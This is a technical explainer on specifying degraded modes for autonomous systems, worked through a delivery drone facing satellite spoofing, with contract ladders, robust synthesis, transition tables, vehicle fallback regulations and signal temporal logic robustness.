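| 1 | Both position sources are within 2 m of the truth | Stay in the corridor, deliver the parcel, never sink faster than 3 m/s |
| 2 | The satellite receiver may report anything; the camera is within 2 m of the truth | Stay in the corridor, land within 60 seconds of entering degraded navigation, never sink faster than 3 m/s |
| 3 | Both sources may report anything | Never sink faster than 3 m/s |

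A receiver that "may report anything" may also report correctly, so on a normal flight all three hypotheses hold and all three contracts apply. When the attacker sends false satellite signals, H1 fails and the drone no longer has to deliver the parcel, but H2 still holds, so it must still stay in its corridor and land.

### Why the corridor is missing from the last rung

The drone's designers wanted the corridor to be an invariant in every mode. On rung 3, no controller can guarantee it.

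Suppose a drone's controller depends on two sources for its sideways position. On the first flight, the air is calm, the drone is on its route and both sources report its position correctly. On the second, a crosswind of 2 m/s pushes the drone sideways while an attacker feeds it the same positions as on the first flight. The controller receives the same information both times, so it gives the same commands. After 20 seconds, the drone on the second flight is 40 m from its route and 10 m outside the corridor. A better algorithm would not help, because the readings are the same on both flights.

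The drone might not detect that it is on rung 3, because it enters degraded navigation when the two sources differ by more than 10 m, and here they agree perfectly. If the attacker is careless and the drone does detect it, an immediate landing from 60 m at 3 m/s still takes 20 seconds, during which the same crosswind can again carry the drone 40 m.

The designers now have to decide what to do about the people under the neighbouring flight path. They could add a third source of position, such as motion sensors that estimate how far the drone has drifted, and include it in the trusted base. They could have the drone fly lower or only in lighter wind, which would reduce drift during a landing but would not help if the drone fails to detect the attack. Otherwise they must state that the corridor guarantee depends on an uncompromised camera. The only invariant left on all three rungs would then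 be the limit on sinking speed, which protects people from a plummeting drone but not from one in the wrong place.

If an attacker falsifies the camera's position estimate while the satellite receiver's remains correct, neither H1 nor H2 holds, so the drone is on rung 3 despite having a working position source. A 10 m disagreement between the two doesn't show which is wrong, so the drone would switch to degraded navigation, rely on the camera and possibly leave the corridor.

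The rungs of a ladder follow a single order, but assumptions can fail in any combination. Ten independent assumptions can hold or fail in 1,024 combinations, and Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues consider it an undue burden for users to specify the right behaviour for every one. Designers therefore specify behaviour for a few combinations and leave the rest to the lower rungs.

### Being ready to step down

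*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2014) develops such a ladder for synthesized controllers. Its first example is an automated warehouse. If every product is in stock and the storage machinery works, the robots deliver complete orders. If some products are missing, they deliver whatever they can. If the storage slots fail as well, the robots only put away the goods that suppliers bring. Each tier has its own model of the environment, and a lower tier's model must allow everything that a higher tier's model allows.

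Weaker goals alone do not make stepping down safe, so the framework also forbids a controller on a higher tier from doing anything that the controller below it would not do. For example, with two uncompromised position sources, the drone could fly 20 m to one side of its route and still satisfy G1. If an attack began there, the drone could drift up to another 25 m before completing the switch, ending up as far as 45 m from its route. To be able to keep G2 later, it has to stay near the middle of the corridor even in normal operation.

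Given this restriction, D'Ippolito and colleagues state a theorem that if the environment behaves as a tier's model allows, the system achieves the goals of that tier and every tier below it. The theorem requires software that always reacts fast enough to avoid delaying its environment. The framework also has to detect when events contradict a model, which is hard when an attacker supplies false but plausible readings.

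They tested the idea in simulation with a robot that carries objects between three locations and cannot sense where it is. On the top tier, each move succeeds, so the robot can work out its location by counting moves. On the middle tier, a move may fall short or overshoot, but the robot can still avoid picking objects up at their drop-off point. On the third tier, a move may lead anywhere. The robot loses track of its location, so the designers dropped the drop-off guarantee and kept only the rule against picking up a second object while holding one. The drone loses its corridor guarantee for the same reason. Below these tiers is one whose goal is "true", which any behaviour satisfies. It offers no protection, but it makes the theory complete because the system can always fall back to it.

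*Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)* (2020) extends this approach and requires the system to degrade no further than necessary. The next section covers the rules for switching between modes.

### What happens between the rungs

The three implications apply to whole flights. If the attacker transmits for one second and then stops, H1 has still failed for that flight, so the drone no longer has to deliver its parcel. The hypotheses also do not describe the second or so in which the drone is changing modes.

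Prabhu and colleagues address this gap with four demands on a specification language. It should be able to express:

1. how a monitor recognises that a component is under attack;
2. that a short disruption has effects of a stated size, for no longer than a stated time;
3. what must hold during the transition, for example while conditions return from H2 to H1;
4. how the system settles after its hypotheses have changed.

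The drone's specification meets the first demand with the 10 m disagreement, at least when the attacker doesn't control both sources. It sets a limit of one second for the transition into degraded navigation, and avoids the transition back by keeping the drone in degraded navigation until it lands. As a result, even a brief attack prevents the delivery, but the designers don't have to specify how a drone should resume using a receiver that has just reported false positions.

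Prabhu and colleagues also warn that adding modes makes the software larger, which gives attackers more openings. They suggest writing the modes in restricted forms that are easier to implement and verify, even if performance suffers.

### From one component to the next

So far the contracts have treated the drone as a single block, but inside it, navigation software estimates the position and passes it to the flight controller. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024), in *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, prove a rule for such chains of components. If every output that the first component's guarantee permits satisfies the second component's assumption, the chain has a valid contract that combines the first component's assumption with the second component's guarantee.

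Suppose the navigation software guarantees an error of at most 2 m by day, and the flight controller guarantees that the drone stays in the corridor if the error is at most 3 m. The navigation guarantee then satisfies the flight controller's assumption. At dusk the camera images get worse, and the navigation software falls back to a degraded guarantee of 6 m. This exceeds the 3 m limit, so the flight controller's guarantee no longer applies, even though the navigation software has met its contract throughout.

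The flight controller therefore needs a second contract that assumes an error of up to 6 m. It could meet this contract by flying the drone at 5 m/s. The drone would then cover 5 m instead of 15 m during the one-second switch, leaving 15 m of the corridor instead of 5 m for braking and position errors. The flight controller's degraded assumption is thus the degraded guarantee of the component that supplies its input. In the extreme case, a component is compromised and guarantees nothing, so whatever receives its output must cope with every value it could send.

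Components that depend on each other are harder to handle. The navigation software guarantees an accurate position estimate only while the drone flies smoothly, because sharp manoeuvres blur the camera images, but the flight controller guarantees smooth flight only while it has an accurate position estimate. *Compositional Synthesis for Linear Systems via Convex Optimization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) calls this the circularity problem, because each guarantee changes the assumptions of other components.

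If both guarantees fail at the same instant, neither component has broken its contract, because each guarantee applies only while the other holds. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud call this ordinary contract satisfaction "weak" and show that it is not enough for feedback loops. Their strong version requires a guarantee to last slightly longer than its assumption. If the navigation software had to provide a good position for another fifth of a second after smooth flight ended, the two guarantees could no longer fail together.

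A loop can also make a small problem grow. Prabhu and colleagues warn that a degraded component X may degrade component Y, which then degrades X further. Suppose each metre of position error makes the drone sway by 2 degrees, and each degree of sway adds 0.25 m of position error. Each trip round the loop then multiplies an error by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. An initial error of 4 m adds another 2 m, then 1 m, then 0.5 m, and the total approaches 8 m. If each degree of sway added 0.6 m instead, the factor would be 1.2, and each trip would add more error than the last.

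Control engineers call these multipliers gains. The small-gain condition requires the product of the gains round a loop to be less than 1. *Compositional small-gain and small-phase stability analysis* (2026) uses this condition to check a large linear system from the bottom up, bounding the gain of each small loop and then treating that loop as a single component at the next level. A product above 1 doesn't prove that errors will grow, because the timing of the signals may still keep the loop stable. The designers of the dusk contract should therefore check whether 6 m is the error before or after it has gone round the loop. The gains describe only components that work as designed, since an attacker who controls the navigation software can send a large error without waiting for the drone to sway.

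### Bounding the damage by a ratio

Robust synthesis avoids the need to write a rung for each kind of failure. Bloem, Greimel and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Robust Systems*, count how often the environment violates its assumptions and how often the system violates its guarantees. A system is k-robust if, at every moment of every trace,

system violations ≤ k × environment violations + d

where d is a fixed number. A smaller k is better. With k = 1, each additional violation by the environment allows at most one more by the system. The constant d allows a few violations that don't depend on the environment at all, so the designers also require that a system commit no violations while its assumptions hold.

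The paper's example is another arbiter with two users. It must grant each request at the next moment but may never grant both users access at once, and it assumes that the users never make requests simultaneously. Three arbiters satisfy the basic specification. If both users make requests at ten successive moments, and each unanswered request counts as one violation, they compare as follows:

- One arbiter grants neither request when they clash, which leaves 20 requests unanswered for 10 environment violations (k = 2).
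- Another always grants one of the two, which leaves 10 unanswered (k = 1).
- The last is not robust for any k. After a single clash, it can ignore the second user for ever, even if that user makes every later request alone.

A synthesis tool produced the last of these from the ordinary specification. To build the better ones, Bloem and colleagues treat synthesis as a game in which the system's objective is to minimize the ratio of the two counts. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) describes a tool that builds robust controllers from GR(1) specifications. With these controllers, finitely many violations of the environment's step conditions cause only finitely many violations of the system's step conditions.

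Counting violations doesn't work for "eventually" requirements, because no observer can catch a violation of one. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues instead count how many requirements are broken. In their example, five philosophers sit at a round table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. Each needs two chopsticks to eat, and a scheduler decides who may eat, assuming that everyone eventually stops eating. If one philosopher never stops, a scheduler that serves one person at a time leaves the other four hungry. A scheduler that serves fixed pairs leaves three hungry, and one that replaces each diner as soon as possible leaves two.

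To demand the best result, they add an implication such as "if at least four of the five assumptions hold, at least three philosophers eventually eat whenever they are hungry". These implications again form a ladder, but each rung depends on how many assumptions are broken, not on which ones. A ladder with k implications is a Generalized Reactivity formula of rank k. The time their synthesis algorithm needs includes a factor of k!, so it grows quickly as implications are added.

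### What ladders and ratios give up

The ratio has a weakness under attack because the attacker chooses the number of environment violations. Suppose the drone's trace has ten rows per second, k is 1, and each row outside the corridor counts as one violation by the drone. An attacker who sends false positions for a minute causes 600 environment violations, so the drone can spend a minute outside its corridor and still be 1-robust.

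The designers could give leaving the corridor an infinite cost, as Bloem, Greimel and colleagues allow, so that no finite k would permit it. But if both position sources can report any value, no controller can avoid that cost, and the designers are back at rung 3.

A ratio also does not specify which guarantee degrades. The arbiter with k = 1 can favour the same user at every clash, so the other user gets nothing. Georgescu and colleagues criticise robust synthesis because it generally gives designers no precise control over which guarantees degrade or how far the system may stray. Designers can weight violations differently, but they must then decide how many late parcels are as bad as one second over a neighbouring flight path. The method also considers only the worst case, so it does not distinguish between two controllers with the same worst ratio, even if one performs badly on every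 flight and the other only rarely.

With a ladder, the designers choose in advance what to give up, so the drone can abandon the delivery and still stay in its corridor as long as the camera's readings are correct. But the rungs are coarse. A false position lasting a tenth of a second puts the drone on the same rung as an hour of jamming, and a combination of failures that nobody wrote down may put it on the bottom rung when it could have done better. If no rung fits what happened, somebody has to change the specification afterwards, a step that Georgescu and colleagues try to automate.

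One specification can use both methods. A ladder suits the corridor because a single violation there may injure someone. Late deliveries are tolerable in small numbers, so a ratio suits them. Prabhu and colleagues similarly ask for guarantees about how well a system satisfies a property, not just whether it does.

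## Modes and the rules for moving between them

The ladder of contracts specifies what the drone must guarantee on each rung. The drone also needs rules for moving between rungs, because an attacker who can influence those moves can choose which guarantees still apply.

Engineers usually write the rules as a state machine. The system is always in one of a few named states, which here are the modes, and it can change state only through transitions that the designers have listed. The specification of a mode has five parts. For degraded navigation they are:

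- Entry condition: the camera has a good match with the map, and its position differs from the satellite position by more than 10 m.
- Permitted actions: steer by the camera, descend, and land inside the corridor. The drone may not carry on to the customer.
- Time limit: 60 seconds from entry to landing.
- Exit condition: the drone has landed, or it can no longer rely on the camera.
- Return to nominal: only a technician can authorise it, after the landing.

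It is easy to forget to specify who decides when the system returns to normal operation. If the specification names nobody, the software makes that decision using readings that the attacker may still control.

### What the drone can observe

In *Structuring Specifications with Modes*, Iliasov, Dotti and Romanovsky define a mode as a pair A/G, where A is an assumption about the current state and G is a guarantee about how the state may change. This resembles a contract, but they also require that exactly one mode's assumption hold in every state that the system's invariant permits. The drone's ladder doesn't meet this condition, because all three of its hypotheses hold at once on a normal flight.

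Each mode needs both a hypothesis about the world and an entry condition the drone can measure. The drone cannot observe whether a hypothesis such as "the camera is within 2 m of the truth" holds, so the entry condition has to use something else, such as the distance between its two position estimates. The designers then need an argument that these measurements lead the drone to a mode whose hypothesis is true. No transition rule helps if an attacker falsifies both position sources consistently, because the drone then measures nothing unusual.

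### The drone's transition table

After an emergency landing, the drone needs one more state, "grounded", in which its motors are off and it waits for a technician. The table covers the drone's operation from take-off onward.

| Current state | What the drone observes | Next state | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal delivery | Good camera match, positions at most 10 m apart | Nominal delivery | No limit |
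| Nominal delivery | Good camera match, positions more than 10 m apart | Degraded navigation | 1 second to switch |
| Nominal delivery | Anything else | Immediate landing | 1 second to switch |
| Degraded navigation | In the air, good camera match, switch confirmed or less than 1 second old | Degraded navigation | 60 seconds from entry to landing |
| Degraded navigation | In the air, anything else | Immediate landing | 1 second to switch |
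| Immediate landing | In the air | Immediate landing | 20 seconds from a height of 60 m |
| Degraded navigation or immediate landing | On the ground | Grounded | At once |
| Grounded | A technician's signed release | Nominal delivery | No limit |

### Four checks

Every situation must have a mode. The constraints from the hazard analysis would not have met this requirement, because their 10 m rule compares two positions and the camera may not provide one over fresh snow. The drone would then have stayed in nominal delivery and relied on the satellite receiver alone, which an attacker could have exploited by waiting for snow. The row "anything else" covers such situations.

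Iliasov and colleagues' condition leaves a smaller gap, because it covers only states that satisfy the invariant. A drone already 31 m from its route has broken the invariant, so it might have no mode when it most needs one. Beggs and Tucker (2018), in *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour*, propose more broadly that the software of an autonomous system should cope with any data it may receive from its physical components. They also allow for modes that have no reliable mathematical model, such as one for broken equipment. The drone's immediate landing mode is of this kind.

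No two modes may apply to the same situation. Suppose the designers had written "positions more than 10 m apart" without requiring a good match. If one snowy field looked like another, the camera could report a poor match 40 m away, and two rows of the table would apply. One part of the software might start steering by the camera while another began an immediate landing. Designers can make the conditions exclusive, as in the table, or rank the modes and use the most cautious one that applies.

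The drone must not switch between modes indefinitely. If it returned to nominal delivery as soon as the reported position came within 10 m of the camera's, an attacker could keep it switching by moving the reported position back and forth between 9 m and 11 m away. The 60-second clock would restart each time the drone entered degraded navigation.

Control engineers often prevent flipping between modes by using two thresholds, which is called hysteresis. The drone could enter degraded navigation at 10 m and leave it only below 3 m. Between 3 m and 10 m either mode is acceptable, so the drone stays in its current one. The second check still works if "situation" includes the current mode. Hysteresis handles noise well because random errors seldom cross the whole gap. It does little against an attacker who controls the satellite position and can switch the reading between 2 m and 11 m at will.

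The table uses a latch instead, so once the drone has left a mode, it can't return without outside permission. This makes it easy to prove that the drone can't flip back and forth between modes. If nominal delivery is numbered 3, degraded navigation 2, immediate landing 1 and grounded 0, every mode change during a flight lowers the number, so there can be at most three changes.

Every degraded mode must be able to reach a safe end state, so the drone needs both a path of arrows to "grounded" and enough time to follow it. Descending from 60 m takes 20 seconds, and switching to immediate landing takes up to one second. If the drone always begins its descent within 39 seconds of entering degraded navigation, it can lose the camera at any moment, switch to immediate landing and still be on the ground within the original 60 seconds. If it starts later, it may miss the deadline.

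The cruise control that Iliasov and colleagues use as their case study shows how a system can get stuck in error handling. When another part of the car reports a fault, the driver takes over and the system enters an error-handling mode. This mode is supposed to end in normal driving or, if the fault is irreversible, in a degraded mode without cruise control until the driver switches off the ignition. But the formal guarantee for error handling allows each step to leave the system where it was, so without a time limit, a system could handle the same error forever and still satisfy the guarantee.

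The safe end state depends on the machine. In *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems*, the report of a research seminar, Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola (2024) point out that some autonomous systems must keep operating to stay safe. For example, a drone at 60 m would fall if it cut its own power, whereas a warehouse robot can usually do so safely.

### The minimal risk condition

For a driverless car, the end state is called the minimal risk condition. The standard definition comes from J3016, the engineering association SAE International's document on the six levels of driving automation. The 2021 edition defines the term as a stable, stopped condition to which a user or the automated driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

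J3016 calls the response that leads to the minimal risk condition the "fallback". It is needed when a failure affects the driving or the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for, such as a particular kind of road or weather. At level 3, a human must be ready to take over and either drive on or stop the car. At levels 4 and 5, the system must reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

In "minimal risk condition", "minimal" means relative to the other options available at the time. According to the vocabulary entry *Minimal risk condition* from BSI, the British standards body, the form this condition takes depends heavily on where the vehicle operates and why it has to stop. For example, a car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might steer to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser scanner might halt on the spot. A specification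 with a single "stop safely" mode would hide the choice between these responses.

UN Regulation 157 is a set of transition rules with legal force. It governs automated lane keeping systems, which Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes as controlling a car's steering and speed for extended periods on motorway-type roads. It originally applied up to 60 km/h. An amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the maximum to 130 km/h, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* gives 4 January 2023 as the date on which that series of amendments entered into force. (UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe.)

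When the system reaches a limit, it issues a transition demand, a warning that the driver must take over. The rules then run as follows:

1. The system keeps driving while it warns. The car also suspends any UNECE-regulated display that the driver was using for something else, such as a film.
2. After at most 4 seconds, the system must escalate the warning.
3. If the driver has still not taken over, the system may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand. It may begin at once if the car or the system has a severe failure.
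4. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².
5. After the manoeuvre, nobody can reactivate the system until the driver has restarted the car.

When the system can foresee an event, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough that the car can still stop before reaching it.

At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 m in those 10 seconds and another 160 m while braking at 4 m/s². The fallback therefore needs more than half a kilometre and about 19 seconds, and the system that requested help must still be able to drive for most of that time. That is a reasonable assumption if the lane markings are fading, but a poor one if an attacker has taken over the steering software. In that case the exception for severe failures matters, provided that the car can detect the failure.

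In June 2026, the UN forum responsible for vehicle rules went further and approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, one for each of two international agreements.

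Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said they would do so in roughly a month, while The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes an official who expected January 2027. The later date is more plausible for the UN regulation because Regulation 157 took about as long, from 24 June 2020 to its entry into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record.

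Documents for the new rules use the term "mitigated risk condition". According to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules determine when a vehicle must reach this condition but not how it gets there or where it stops. The vehicle is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on, which could be in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. In mode-specification terms, the regulation sets the entry condition and leaves most of the permitted actions to the manufacturer.

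### A degraded mode is itself a target

A competitor could ruin the delivery company's business without crashing a drone. A transmitter that makes the satellite position jump by 11 m is enough, because the specification then requires the drone to abandon its parcel and land.

Hutzler, Klaudel and colleagues, in *An autonomous vehicle in a connected environment*, describe a method that makes this visible. It searches a model of a vehicle's hardware and software for the cheapest sequence of steps to a damaging outcome, using costs that experts assign to each step. Suppose an attacker can move the system from configuration c₁ to configuration c₂ at a cost of κ. The designers add a monitor that detects c₂ and moves the system to a fallback configuration. The attacker now has two options:

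c₁ → fallback(c₂), at cost κ

c₁ → c₂, at cost κ + μ(c₂)

where μ(c₂) is the cost of bypassing the monitor. Take invented figures for the drone, with a cost of 5 to send false satellite positions and 20 more to defeat the comparison with the camera. The monitor has raised the price of pushing the drone out of its corridor from 5 to 25. The price of stopping the delivery is still 5. Hutzler and colleagues note that triggering the monitor can limit how far the attacker gets afterwards, which is the reason for having one. But for an attacker who only wants disruption, the fallback is the goal.

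Forcing the drone into degraded navigation can also be the first step in a larger attack. In nominal delivery, an attacker has to deceive both position sources consistently, because the drone compares them. In degraded navigation, the drone ignores the satellite receiver, so it has nothing to compare the camera with. An attacker can force that mode with a radio and then mislead the camera with printed terrain on the ground. This is similar to a downgrade attack in computer security, which makes two computers fall back to an older, weaker form of encryption. To test the drone against this kind of attack, the designers should begin some of their attack exercises with it already in degraded navigation.

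Fallback software may also be the worst-tested part of the machine, since it seldom runs. Iliasov and colleagues cite field experience with telephone switching systems, where design faults in exception handling and recovery caused up to two thirds of failures. The figure comes from a 1989 publication and may not apply to modern vehicles, although their fallback software also seldom runs.

### Traffic cones in San Francisco

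In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco found they could immobilise a driverless taxi by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car stopped, switched on its hazard lights and stayed there until somebody removed the cone. The group Safe Street Rebel publicised the method while California's regulator was deciding whether to let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid services.

The protesters met the entry condition for stopping by putting a cone on the car's bonnet, without breaking into any software. Stopping is a sensible response to an unexplained object there, and the car had little basis for distinguishing the cone from debris after a collision. The weakness was in the exit condition, because the car couldn't remove the cone and had no permitted action that would help. The operator needed a person on the scene to end a mode that a protester could start in a few seconds.

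A cone attack is easy but limited in scale, since somebody has to walk up to every car. A trigger that works by radio would be more worrying because the attacker wouldn't have to approach each one.

### A fallback for the wrong accident

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her as it braked. The robotaxi was not under attack. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 6 m.

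Cruise explained in its recall of 950 vehicles that the software had classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is right after some collisions, since a car stopped in a lane can cause another crash. In this case the software tried to pull the car out of traffic when it should have kept it still, and Cruise changed the software accordingly.

A designer could have checked the transition table for gaps, overlaps and flipping without finding this fault. Each collision had a response, and the response led to a stable stop at the roadside. The fault was that the situation was matched to the wrong row. The specification also needed a requirement on how the vehicle reaches the end state, such as that after striking anything, it must not move until it has established that nobody is under it or in its way. The vehicle would then have to treat "unknown" as "somebody may be there".

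The distinction between the end state and the way there came up again during work on the 2026 rules, which require manufacturers to report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition. In a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE points out that this item doesn't cover cases where a vehicle reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, or where conflicts with other road users occur on the way. An injury would presumably have to be reported on other grounds, but a near miss during a pull-over might not be, even though it would be the best warning that a fallback doesn't suit its situation.

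An attacker could exploit this kind of fault by faking the evidence for one accident during another. The drone has an equivalent choice between landing under camera guidance and landing immediately where it is. Landing immediately is more dangerous over a motorway, and an attacker who can blind the camera with a bright light may be able to choose where the drone comes down.

### When a whole fleet degrades at once

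On 20 December 2025, a power cut, not an attack, disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo vehicles stalled in the streets.

Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and that they had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. However, a car sometimes sends a request for remote staff to confirm its interpretation of the scene, and the power cut caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Cars waited for answers, some of them at junctions, and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service and said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

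Each car's behaviour would have been reasonable if it had been the only one in doubt, but a shared resource can run out quickly. Suppose ten staff each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If the fleet sends 15 a minute, hardly any car waits. If it sends 30, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour it holds 300 requests, and a new one has to wait 15 minutes.

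The transition table describes a single vehicle, so no check on it can reveal this problem. The mode depended on an unstated assumption that other vehicles would seldom need help at the same moment. Vehicles with the same software, sensors and map are likely to violate that assumption, because whatever confuses one also confuses the rest. Someone who wanted to stop a fleet could look for such a common cause. For 200 delivery drones in one city, a strong false satellite signal might be enough, and the drones would then look for landing places in the same few streets.

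### Making the fallback harder to exploit

One reply is to add more modes between full operation and a complete stop, so that a small trigger has a small effect. The drone currently lands immediately whenever the camera loses its match, so on a route that crosses a pond it could land in the water. Its designers could add a mode that flies at 5 m/s wherever the map predicts poor matching. At that speed, false positions can move the drone sideways by no more than 5 m per second. If the drone waits 2 seconds for the match to return and then takes 1 second to switch modes, it can move up to 15 m sideways. Adding the 10 m of drift that may have gone unnoticed beforehand gives 25 m, the same distance that the original calculation allowed.

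However, more modes mean more transitions to check. Four modes have at most 12 transitions between them, and six have at most 30. An attacker may also want to force the system into one of the extra modes, so a mode is worth adding only if it prevents a landing that would otherwise happen often.

Authenticated triggers are a second defence. If the operator can order a drone to land by radio, the drone should accept only a cryptographically signed command that includes a fresh number, so that an attacker cannot forge a command or replay an old one. Authentication doesn't help with physical triggers, such as traffic cones. It also can't protect the drone's main trigger, a disagreement between two sensors, because any false signal can cause one. For these triggers, the designers can require independent evidence before the system gives up much of its function. A drone that detects an 11 m disagreement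 might use its motion sensors to check which of the two positions is physically possible.

Requiring more evidence also delays the response to real trouble. The drone has one second to switch, so any further check has to fit into that second. The amount of evidence required should depend on how much harm the transition can do. Slowing down needs little evidence, while landing in a street should need more. Returning to nominal delivery should need the most, because a wrong return restores everything the degraded mode took away from the attacker. Hutzler and colleagues leave recovery out of their model, arguing that in such systems it is complex and often involves a human decision.

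Fleets need limits of their own. The delivery company could restrict its control centre to landing five drones a minute unless a second person approves, so that one stolen account cannot bring down 200. The limit must apply only to commands from the centre. If it also applied to a drone's own safety transitions, the sixth drone attacked in a minute would have to keep flying on false positions. Designers can limit the harm from many safety transitions happening together by assigning each stretch of route its own landing sites and making sure that no degraded mode depends on a prompt answer from a person. They can also simulate the whole fleet in degraded navigation at once, which would probably have exposed a backlog like Waymo's.

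The latch is the hardest compromise. It stops the drone from flipping between modes and keeps an attacker from influencing when it returns to nominal delivery, but it also means that any false alarm or brief attack leaves the drone on the ground waiting for a technician. If the company flies 1,000 deliveries a day and 1% of them trigger a false alarm, ten drones a day will be grounded. The designers could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold from 10 m to 12 m, but that would use up 2 of the 5 m they had kept for braking and camera errors.

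A latch can be weaker for some causes than for others. The cruise control's latch, for example, holds only after an irreversible fault. This works when the car can distinguish reversible from irreversible faults, but a drone can't easily distinguish a temporary reflection off a tall building from an attack that has paused.

The designers could instead allow the drone a fixed number of returns per flight. With k returns it can change mode at most 2k + 3 times, so it still can't switch forever. The 60-second clock must keep running from the first entry, or the designers must accept a longer flight. One return would save most of the deliveries that a single reflection now ruins, but an attacker could still ruin a delivery by transmitting a second time. The drone also has to store the count where a restart of the navigation computer can't erase it, or an attacker who can crash that computer gets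 unlimited returns.

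## How far and for how long behaviour may deviate

The drone's rules contain numbers, such as a 30 m corridor and a 60-second limit, but checking a trace against them gives only a pass or fail. A drone that stays within 1 m of its route passes, and so does one that comes within 10 cm of the corridor's edge, even though a slight push from an attacker would take the second drone outside. To quantify permitted deviation, designers have to measure margins on recorded flights and bound the deviation on future ones.

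### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a temporal logic for quantities that vary over time, such as distances and speeds. Its basic statements compare a measurement with a number, as in d ≤ 30. A robustness value says by how much a trace satisfies or violates an STL requirement. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the usual rules for calculating it:

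- For a comparison, the value is the margin. If the drone is 12 m from its route, d ≤ 30 has the value 30 − 12 = 18 m.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest.

A positive result means that the trace satisfies the requirement, and a negative one means that it doesn't. Here is a short flight with four measurements:

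| | 0 s | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from route, d | 2 m | 9 m | 14 m | 6 m |
| Margin for d ≤ 30 | 28 m | 21 m | 16 m | 24 m |
| Margin for d ≤ 5 | 3 m | −4 m | −9 m | −1 m |

The corridor requirement □ (d ≤ 30) has a robustness of 16 m, the smallest number in its row. The requirement to be within 5 m of the route at some point, ◇ (d ≤ 5), has a robustness of 3 m. The requirement to always be within 5 m, □ (d ≤ 5), has a robustness of −9 m.

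Any other flight whose distances differ from this flight's by less than 16 m at every moment also stays in the corridor. An attack that could displace the drone by at most 10 m would therefore not have pushed it out on this flight.

Robustness values need care when a specification mixes units. If the drone sinks at 2.5 m/s, it has a margin of 0.5 m/s below its 3 m/s limit. Joining this requirement to the corridor requirement with "and" gives min(16, 0.5) = 0.5, which compares metres with metres per second. Designers can avoid this by first dividing each margin by its limit, which gives 0.53 for the corridor and 0.17 for the sinking speed.

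"Always" also depends only on the worst moment. A drone gets −5 m whether it spends a tenth of a second or an hour 35 m from its route. That is acceptable for the corridor, which the drone must never leave. For a requirement that the drone may break briefly, the designers also need to know how long the violation lasted.

### Recovery time and durability

Chen and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that should keep to its lane. A crowding neighbour may force it over the line now and then, so "always in the lane" is too strict. What matters is that the car returns quickly and then stays in its lane for a good while. They express this for any requirement φ as

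¬φ U[0,α] □[0,β) φ

where U means "until". The requirement may be false for at most α seconds, and once it becomes true it must stay true for at least β seconds. The score is a pair of numbers:

(α − recovery time, duration of the recovery − β)

Suppose the delivery drone should normally stay within 10 m of its route, with α = 20 and β = 60. A gust carries it 13 m away. It returns after 15 seconds and stays within 10 m for the next 100 seconds. It scores (5, 40) because it recovered 5 seconds before the deadline and the recovery lasted 40 seconds longer than required.

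The formula applies to the first return. A looser version, ◇[0,α] □[0,β) φ, is also satisfied by a drone that comes back briefly, swings out again and then settles before the deadline. Putting "always" in front of the whole formula makes it cover every recovery on a flight, and the result is that of the worst one.

There may be no single worst recovery, however. If one recovery scores (2, 5) for speed and durability and another scores (3, 3), the drone recovered faster in the second case but the recovery did not last as long. Chen and colleagues keep both pairs. One pair beats another if it is at least as good on both numbers and better on one, and they call a set of pairs non-dominated if no pair in it beats another. Combining the two numbers into one would have required deciding how many seconds of delay are worth one second of durability.

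The method compares signs before sizes, so it ranks the pair (1, 1) above (−2, 3). The −2 means that the system missed its recovery deadline, while a system with (1, 1) meets both limits. Without the sign comparison, the two pairs would be incomparable, because each is higher in one value.

#### A package delivery and a flock

Chen and colleagues tried the method on a simulated quadcopter that delivered packages to two rooftops in 130 seconds. The load made it spiral as it climbed, so it repeatedly broke the requirement to stay at least 1.5 m from buildings. They set α and β to 4 seconds. The quadcopter began hovering over one rooftop 3.9 seconds late and over the other 4.2 seconds late, so its recovery scores were 0.1 and −0.2.

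The score for keeping away from buildings depended heavily on where they put "always":

- With "always" inside the formula, recovery means that the quadcopter has begun a stretch without any further violations. This took 77.3 seconds, which gives a recovery score of −73.3.
- With "always" in front, the score describes the worst individual recovery. This took 4.25 seconds, for a score of −0.25.

Both numbers describe the same flight. Anyone who compares two drones by their recovery scores has to check that the formulas match.

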